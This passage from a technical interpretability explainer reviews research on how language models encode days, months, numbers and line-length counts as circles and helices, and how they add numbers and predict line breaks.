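3. To change Monday to Thursday, set the activation so that the probe's output is Thursday's point, and replace everything outside the probe's plane with its average over all the prompts.
4. Run the rest of the model and compare the logit of the original answer with that of the answer for Thursday.

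Step 3 uses only the label "Thursday" and copies nothing from a prompt about Thursday. The averaging removes any other trace of Monday at that token. Across 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches, moving the point on the circle in early layers had almost the same effect as replacing the token's entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. Moving the point usually worked better than copying all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. In earlier layers, two dimensions out of 4,096 hold nearly everything the models use to identify the day in the prompt.

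Patching in the plane found by clustering SAE directions worked nearly as well as patching in a plane fitted by a probe. In layer 8 of Mistral, it moved the average logit difference to −2.01, against −2.58 for the probe's plane (lower values mean a stronger switch to the new answer).

They also tried points inside and outside the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to twice the radius. They concluded from the model's answers that the angle encodes the day. I doubt that this shows the model treats the plane as a single two-dimensional feature. Seven separate linear detectors, one pointing at each day, would also divide the plane into seven wedges if the strongest detector determined the answer.

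These patches also don't show how the model does the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced questions such as "what month is six months after August?" through Llama 3.1 8B, and found that layer 18 combines the two inputs at the final token. Circular probes could not reliably find the answer's circle at that token until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18 the model adds ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, using the same periodic number code as in plain arithmetic (related to the helix in the next section). Later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. Copying from a month question into a plain sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114.

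In Llama 3.1, the circle supplies the starting month, but the addition uses a different representation. Engels and colleagues' description of the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks therefore looks too strong, at least for this model. Their experiments are compatible with the Llama 3.1 results because they patched the token that names the day or month, and the addition happens later, at the final token.

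### Is a circle non-linear?

Engels and colleagues titled the first version of their paper, from May 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. It prompted Olah to distinguish one-dimensional features from mathematically linear ones in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A circle can still be linear in the mathematical sense, because scaling any point on it traces a ray from the centre, and each ray has a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday" at varying strengths. Someone who only wants to detect or add "Tuesday" can use that ray like any other direction.

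Engels and colleagues accepted this and added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. They now describe the circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their revised hypothesis keeps the sum from *Toy Models of Superposition* but replaces each direction with a matrix:

activation = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

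Each f is now a short list of numbers, and each V maps its list into a subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. The number of such subspaces can provably still grow exponentially with the dimension of the activation.

The circle is a counterexample to the claim that every feature is a single line if it is one feature rather than seven that share a plane. Probing can't settle which it is. The days form a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other six, so a linear probe can detect any one day. However, no linear function of the plane rises steadily from Monday to Sunday, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle.

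Olah suggested that it would be more natural to think of the circle as one feature if it were continuous, for example if the model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues reported something like this in layer 30 of Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the day before and "very late" moved it towards the day after. In the circles from Mistral's SAE, "weekend" also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

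Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps between days more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days and moved the activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between.

They then looked for inputs whose activations fall between weekdays on the circle. In sentences that gave a clock time and a day, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. Within the plane, the time of day turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it about as far. These small turns also seem to have little effect on the time the model predicts. After "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation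 halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equal shift along a separate early-to-late direction changed it by one to two hours.

Activations did not fill the gaps between days when the prompt left the day uncertain, either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", they stayed close to one of the two days' rays and moved towards the centre, with a radius 21 to 27% smaller when the two days were equally likely. This fits well with Olah's account, in which the angle gives the day and the length gives its strength.

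Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the logits for day names account for much of the staircase, and that one would most expect separate states for a concept with only seven values. Their test on ordinary web text used only passages ending in the name of a day, so it doesn't explain why "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday. Still, I find seven rays a better description of the weekday plane than a continuous ring. This weakens the counterexample, because seven exact points look irreducible only on the softened scores. Under the strict definition they are a mixture, since a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data.

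### Steering in a straight line

The circular geometry also matters for steering, which adds the same vector to every activation. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the other days are evenly spaced, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and the vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43).

| Start | Strength | Result | Distance from centre | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Full | (−0.90, 0.43) | 1.0 | Thursday |
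| Monday | Half | (0.05, 0.22) | 0.22 | Between Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Friday | Full | (−2.80, 0.00) | 2.8 | Between Thursday and Friday |

The vector from Monday to Thursday works as intended only when added to Monday at full strength. At half strength, it leaves the activation near the centre of the circle, where no day is strongly present. Adding it to Friday does not give Monday, so it does not represent "three days later" either. Moving every day forward by three requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector cannot produce.

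In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared straight paths with paths along a fitted curve in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, the model's probabilities passed through the days in order. Along the straight path, they jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers scored each path by how far its outputs were from a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. Straight paths scored 0.93 for days of the week and 1.09 for months, while curved paths scored 0.34 and 0.36.

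Both kinds of path start and end at the same activations, so these scores reflect only what happens in between. The curve through the normal outputs, like the curve through the activations, is interpolated from a few averages. Gupta and colleagues found that steering produces the smooth progression only when it is applied close to the output. On the same prompts, steering at layer 2 produced the staircase.

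The case for steering along the curve is stronger when the quantity is continuous. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model whose predictions follow a normal distribution, and a steering vector equal to the average activation for a mean of 700 minus the average for a mean of 300. The paper reports that adding this vector until the predicted mean reached 500 also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to its original value.

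Curvature may also help explain why steering is unreliable for concepts less tidy than days of the week, but the evidence is indirect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality with Llama 2 7B Chat. Researchers build a steering vector by averaging the differences between activations for examples with and without a behaviour. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the vector's direction separated the two sets of examples well. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. A curved feature would produce this pattern, but so would noisy examples or a behaviour that the model does not represent as a single feature.

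### Why the days and months form circles

The circles probably come from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. They studied word-embedding models, which learn only from such counts. For words i and j, let P_i and P_j be their frequencies and P_ij the frequency with which they occur together. The matrix

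M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

compares each pair's actual co-occurrence with what chance would give, and the embeddings approximate its leading eigenvectors.

If the entries for the twelve months in the co-occurrence matrix depend only on the interval between months, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves, cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12), where m is the month and k is the number of cycles per year. Co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the interval grows, so the slowest wave, k = 1, has the largest eigenvalue. Its cosine and sine give each month two coordinates, which place the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. For a sequence that does not wrap around, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve, a shape that also appears in Claude's representation of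 character counts.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked this on a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. The interval between two months alone explained 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence scores. The months' predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual embeddings, against 0.35 with shuffled labels. The paper also extended the theory to other symmetries, where it predicts different shapes for musical chords and for objects in the night sky.

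When Karkada and colleagues removed all the counts of months appearing together from the Wikipedia matrix, the months still formed a circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Other seasonal words contain enough information to restore the order. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". The theory covers word embeddings, not transformers, but the months have much the same geometry inside large language models.

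In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) obtained the month circle from an even simpler network. Its input was a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and it was trained to reconstruct that list after compressing it into 1,000 dimensions. Each month was a separate input with its own direction, and a linear decoder recovered the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). A circle can therefore consist of twelve ordinary one-dimensional features. The overlap between these features also helps the network, because "December" partly activates "Christmas" and the two words often occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* treated such interference mainly as noise.

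Circles can also form without correlations. Small networks trained on modular addition arrange numbers in circles even when all pairs of numbers occur together equally often, because they use the sines and cosines to compute the answer. Prieto and colleagues call these features value-coding. They use the term presence-coding for features that only mark whether something is present, like the months in their network. The weekday circle in Llama 3.1 looks more like presence-coding, since the gaps between days seem to be empty and the model uses a different code to add days.

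## Numbers stored on a helix and added by rotation

Llama 3.1 8B uses its number code even to add months. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes this code as a helix, a line that winds around several circles as the number grows. The paper also proposes that language models add two numbers by rotation, the way an hour hand at 10 moves three hours to reach 1. The evidence is stronger for the helix than for the rotation. If models do add by rotation, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, so attribution patching scores that are exact for each number separately can add up to a badly wrong total.

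### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. In all three models, every number in these sums is a single token.

They began with GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into waves, showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 as the number increased. The main direction of variation also rose in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99. To capture both patterns, they modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

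- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each function has its own direction in the residual stream, found by linear regression. The fit includes period 100 because that wave was also strong and because people write numbers in base ten.

Each period gives a circle, except period 2, which gives a line because its sine is zero at every whole number. The number 38 has position 0 out of 2, 3 out of 5, 8 out of 10 and 38 out of 100. The short periods help to tell neighbouring numbers apart. The numbers 38 and 39 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and at opposite ends of the line with period 2.

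The waves prove little by themselves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) found them in every pretrained language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in a training corpus. They also trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, developed a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer. But linear probes on the LSTM's embeddings identified a number's last digit no better than chance, while probes on the transformer's embeddings scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A strong period-10 wave means only that the average embeddings for different last digits are far apart. For a probe to work, the embeddings of numbers that share a last digit must also cluster around their average, and the LSTM's were too scattered.

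### Patching in the fitted helix

The better evidence for the helix comes from activation patching. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's value for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with the full activation, its first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a. They also tried five other tasks. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer for each method:

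| Task | Full activation | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, patching in the helix had 86% of the effect of patching in the full activation. It also beat PCA, a demanding comparison because the PCA patch copies nine coordinates of the real activation while the helix patch uses only a formula. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

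The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. It misses about a third of the effect on the equation, even though the model only has to repeat *a*. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the helix for addition but probably represent numbers with additional structure.

Nine functions could fit many patterns, so the researchers checked for overfitting. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the remaining 20%, and one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. They also fitted the period-100 circle without the numbers ending in 3, and those numbers still fell roughly where the curve predicted. They present this as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. Like the weekday circle, though, the helix is an exception only to the "one feature, one direction" claim.

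### The Clock algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza*, discussed below, gave the name "Clock" to a method of addition that *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) had described in a one-layer transformer. That network added numbers modulo a fixed number, so that totals wrapped around as on a clock face. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses a version of it:

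1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with a little help from attention, turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads convert that helix into logits for the answer.

Patching 17 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 80% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of its 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching all the MLPs. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a + b fits the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and these outputs affect the logits mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of each MLP's effect on the logits is direct. At some layers, patching the last token with the nine-function helix for a + b worked better than patching it with 27 principal components.

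The researchers used attribution patching to choose which neurons to examine, because exact patching of all of the roughly 440,000 neurons would have taken too much compute. They kept the top 1%. With every other neuron fixed at its average value, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The chosen neurons are therefore mostly sufficient, but attribution patching may have missed others that matter. The inputs to the chosen neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

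A model could add without circles by representing numbers along a line and adding the lengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number representations. The line fit closely (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, against more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Tiny errors in position are enough to turn 57 into 58. A circle with period 10 puts these two numbers 36 degrees apart, so small errors are less likely to confuse them.

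### Why rotation needs products

For one circle of period T, let x = 2πa/T and y = 2πb/T be the angles of the two numbers. The model has cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y, and needs the cosine and sine of x + y:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Every term multiplies the sine or cosine of a's angle by the sine or cosine of b's angle. No weighted sum of these four inputs can replace the products, because any such sum has the form f(x) + g(y). For any function of that form, the values at (0°, 0°) and (180°, 180°) have the same total as the values at (0°, 180°) and (180°, 0°). For cos(x + y), the totals are 2 and −2. If both numbers are spread evenly around the circle, the best approximation of the form f(x) + g(y) is zero everywhere. The helix's linear term needs no products, because a + b is already a sum.

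A network can get the effect of a product without multiplying. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a method called Pizza. These networks average the two numbers' points on a circle. If the points are at angles x and y, their average lies along the line at half the angle of the sum, |cos((x − y)/2)| from the centre. A step similar to taking an absolute value then recovers the full angle. The method fails when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

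The distinction between Clock and Pizza may not hold. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined these small networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of Clock. In networks of both kinds, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the flat disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. The network still has to combine a and b non-linearly, but does so in the MLP, after a linear sum.

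Nobody has isolated the products in GPT-J either. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the middle MLPs take in the helices for a and b and output the helix for a + b, but they acknowledge that they don't know how the MLPs do this. They still treat the helix for a + b as compelling evidence of the Clock algorithm in all three models. This seems too strong, because any method of addition that ends with the answer in the model's usual representation of numbers would produce the same helix. The fit at the last token was also noticeably weaker in Llama 3.1.

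### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already given a different account of arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. On their account, the models rely on many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than on a single algorithm. Each neuron's rule is something like "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180", and the neuron slightly raises the logits of answers that fit. For 226 − 68, the right answer, 158, gets the highest logit because it fits many of these rules at once.

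They measured each neuron's importance by exact activation patching and found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. They then compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts each rule covered. When an overlap of at least 0.6 counted as a match, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

To test whether the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the prompts that the rule covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but the total support from those neurons for the correct answer was slightly lower.

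The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron whose activation follows a cosine of a + b with period 10 is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues could classify it as a heuristic. Similarly, the heuristic "the first number is even" is a wave with period 2. The accounts disagree about whether the neurons' outputs together form a rotation or only add up as separate contributions to the answer.

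GPT-J's mistakes don't establish whether it adds by rotation, because a collection of rules about last digits would produce the same mistakes. Its wrong answers are 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether it was failing to carry a ten, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They attribute the errors to the final conversion into logits, where the period-10 wave also supports answers 10 away from the right one.

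### Later tests

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They selected the neurons whose activations best distinguished the small sums at each position, such as 7 + 1 in 347 + 231, then copied one group's activations from another prompt. For example, copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 573.

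In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap changed the answer exactly as intended in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The results show more organisation than a loose collection of rules would suggest, but the groups are not sparse, since they contain about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B on average. The main experiments also excluded sums that require carrying, where the digits are no longer independent. The results don't clearly favour the helix either, because the circle with period 100 mixes the tens and units digits.

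Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that write to the subspace holding the sum. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off the layer's other neurons instead, about 99.8% of the total, reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the residual stream, called gate and up, after applying a non-linear function to the gate reading. When the model answers questions about months, days or hours, the gate reading depends on one input and the up reading on the other in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In one neuron, the gate reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. When the model adds plain numbers,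 both readings depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

On its own, that neuron looks like one of Nikankin's heuristics. But the neurons with period 5 all write to the same plane, and their outputs add up to a vector that points to the remainder of the correct sum. We wouldn't expect separate heuristics to line up like this, so the neurons in Llama 3.1 seem to be individual heuristics that together perform something like a rotation.

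Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company behind the work, calls this account "compelling, but incomplete" because Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers by moving the sum around them. On their own, the 28 neurons fail mostly when both numbers are large, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods. The result may not apply to GPT-J, whose MLPs have no gate.

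### Exact scores with the wrong sum

The following example is constructed, and its numbers do not come from a model. Suppose one component supplies a's point on a circle with period 10 and another supplies b's. The output is

M = cos(2π(a + b − 7)/10)

which is the support that this circle would give to the answer 7. With a = 3 and b = 4, M is 1. Changing a to 8 moves its point halfway around the circle and reduces M to −1, a change of −2. Changing b to 9 instead has the same effect. Changing both moves the sum from 7 to 17, a full turn, and leaves M at 1.

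To get the attribution scores, write the points as vectors. The point for 3 is (cos 108°, sin 108°) = (−0.31, 0.95). With b fixed, the identity for cos(x + y) makes M a linear function of this vector, and its gradient at 3 happens to be (−0.31, 0.95) as well. The step from 3 to 8 is (0.62, −1.90), so the score is

(−0.31 × 0.62) + (0.95 × −1.90) = −2

This is exact, and the same calculation for b also gives exactly −2. As with the product xy in the first section, the scores go wrong only when both inputs change and a researcher adds them:

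| Change | Score for a | Score for b | Sum of scores | True joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to 8, b to 9 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| a to 4, b to 5 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.69 |
| a to 4, b to 3 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0 |

The sum can be too large or too small, depending on whether the two rotations cancel or reinforce each other. In the first row, the missing amount is +4, which comes entirely from multiplying the change in a's vector by the change in b's. Checking the individual scores against exact patching would not reveal the problem, because each score is correct.

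If a single activation holds both vectors, it gets the score of −4. The residual stream at GPT-J's last token would hold both after the heads have copied the helices there.

The scores also depend on whether the researcher differentiates M with respect to the vector or to the number a. M peaks at a + b = 7, so its gradient with respect to a is zero there, and the score for changing 3 to 8 would be 0 instead of −2.

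Even the individual scores are exact only if the network multiplies. Under the Pizza method, the output has an extra factor of |cos((x − y)/2)|. Changing 3 to 8 then changes the output by −1.26, while the gradient on the vectors predicts −0.95. Changing both numbers still has no effect, but the two gradient scores add up to −1.90.

In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris define an interaction as the part of an output that remains after subtracting its overall average and the average contribution of each input. In the example, if a and b each take all ten digits equally often, the output averages zero for any fixed a and for any fixed b. So neither number contributes anything on average, and the interaction accounts for the entire output of 1.

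Measuring every interaction in a large model would take a lot of computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that needs less computation, which is to ablate a group of components together and compare the result with the sum of the individual effects. Here, that would mean comparing 0 with −4. A mismatch shows that some components in the group interact, but not which ones, and a match can also occur when interactions cancel.

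## Character counts and line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a language model trained on them learns to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found that the model stores the number of characters in the current line along a curve that resembles the number helix. It compares this count with the line width by rotating the curve for one relative to the curve for the other.

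### What the model has to compute

One prompt has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8 more. The obvious next word, "aluminum", needs 9 including the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

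A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. To predict where a line will break, it has to work out four quantities: the characters so far in the line, the line width (which it must infer from earlier lines), the characters remaining, and the length of the next word, which it has not yet written. Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

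### Ten features on one curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). A probe can do this whenever the counts rise steadily along one direction, as they would on a helix along its axis, so the result does not show that the counts lie on a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for features with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Of its 10 million features, ten responded smoothly to the character count. Each is active over a limited range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The ranges also overlap, so two or three features are active at most counts. At the word "called", for example, one feature for about 35 to 55 characters and another for about 45 to 65 were both active. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when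 an animal is in a particular location.

They also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation between these averages, which form a twisting curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Each feature covers part of the curve, and the relative strengths of neighbouring features give the positions between them.

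The character count is a better counterexample to "one feature, one direction" than the days of the week. Gupta and colleagues found no activations in the gaps between weekdays. Probes for the character count are typically off by about five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap and there are no such gaps. Each of the ten features is still an ordinary direction, as a defender of the linear representation hypothesis can point out, but no single feature represents the count. The count is still linear in Olah's mathematical sense, because it occupies a small linear subspace.

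### Why a curve separates counts better than a line

If a model represents character counts along a straight line, it must either make the vectors for high counts very long or put neighbouring counts very close together. Layer normalisation makes this worse because it removes differences in length, and the directions of points on a line span at most 180 degrees.

A hypothetical example shows how much a curve helps. Suppose the model has to store 150 character counts as vectors no longer than 1. It could space them evenly along a line from −1 to 1, or place them on a circle at 2 degrees per character. It could also use two circles in separate planes, at 2 and 10 degrees per character, each with a radius of 0.71 so that the total length stays at 1.

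| Layout | Dimensions | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.013 |
| One circle | 2 | 0.035 |
| Two circles | 4 | 0.126 |

As on the number helix, the faster circle separates neighbours. It repeats every 36 characters, and the slower circle tells those repeats apart.

As a side effect of the extra resolution, the cosine similarity between two counts represented on two circles falls to −0.10 when they are 18 apart, then rises to 0.65 when they are 36 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a fainter version of this rebound in Haiku and call it ringing. They explain it with an idealised set of vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, which needs many dimensions. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the slowest waves, as in the account of why months form a circle, and the missing fast waves leave ripples. Waves of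 this kind capture at most 10% less of the variation in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which capture as much as possible.

The researchers call rippled curves optimal, but this holds only for the pattern of similarities they assumed. Their result doesn't show that training optimised for that pattern.

### How attention compares the count with the width

Haiku stores the line width at the newline tokens, on a separate curve. A few attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the count at the current token. Their attention score is the dot product of a query from the current token and a key from the newline.

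If character count and line width were single numbers, their dot product would be the two numbers multiplied together. For a width of 50, it would be 2,100 at 42 characters and 3,000 at 60, so it would rise steadily past the end of the line. If count and width are instead vectors on a circle, an attention head can use its weights to rotate the count's vector forward by a fixed angle. The dot product then peaks when the count is a fixed distance short of the width, and the same rotation works for every width.

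Gurnee and colleagues tested this on the model's weights. They trained one probe for each possible count and one for each possible width, then compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a count probe and a width probe never exceeded about 0.25, and was highest when the two numbers were equal. Multiplying the probes by a boundary head's query and key weights raised the maximum close to 1 and shifted it to where the count was slightly smaller than the width. Another head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

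One boundary head is not enough. In the two-circle example, suppose that one head turns the count forward by 8 characters and another by 3. Their scores are:

| Characters remaining | Head turning by 8 | Head turning by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The first head gives the same score at the end of the line as it does 16 characters earlier, but the second head separates the two cases. One of Haiku's boundary heads is similarly ambiguous, with similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. To resolve this, Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output varies along roughly a straight line, and their combined outputs trace a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances up to the end of the line.

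Separate effects do not add up here, as with the two numbers on the helix. Increasing both the count and the line width by ten characters leaves the remaining space unchanged, although either change alone would alter it.

### Does the next word fit?

About a third of the way through the model, some features activate when the end of the line is near, whatever the next word is. Later features combine this with the word the model is about to write. Some activate only if the word is too long for the line and raise the probability of a line break. Others activate when the word just fits and lower that probability.

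To see how the model combines the two quantities, the researchers averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each traces a curve that bends only moderately. If the space remaining runs along one axis and the word length along another, a diagonal line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A linear function can therefore determine whether the word fits without multiplying the two quantities.

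On real text, a flat boundary fitted to these averages distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen line break scored higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the researchers used the word that actually came next, which is not always the one Haiku predicted. The account also leaves out multi-token words and cases where several next words of different lengths are plausible.

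### How the model builds up the count

Several attention heads together compute the character count. Five heads in the first layer predict it with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The attention heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs.

Each of these heads roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last newline. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output supports counts of 5 to 20. It then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens and supports a count of about 40, or less if those tokens are short and more if they are long. Other heads switch at different points. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Heads in the second layer then refine the estimate.

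### Changing the count

To check that the model uses these curves, the researchers edited them. Deleting the count's subspace from one early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens.

They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to other values c:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c

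They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. Editing only the six-dimensional subspace for the character count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Similar edits to the two-dimensional subspace for the number of characters remaining also controlled the line break.

Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in records of code changes they attend to the marker "@@", after which the line's real content begins. In the most surprising test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the ordinary text of the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended partly to the marker, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break, which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested lowered this probability only moderately. The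 few that lowered it a lot were mainly code symbols such as ">>" and "||", and many of these also drew attention away from the newline. This supports the account of the heads because the researchers used it to predict which input would cause a mistake.

### Ten features or one curve?

The features and the curve describe the same activations but are useful for different things. The features made the discovery possible. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching but made little progress, because they did not know that the model kept the character count and line width separate or that it stored the width only at newlines. They identified both quantities and the boundary heads with the help of an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on a single prompt.

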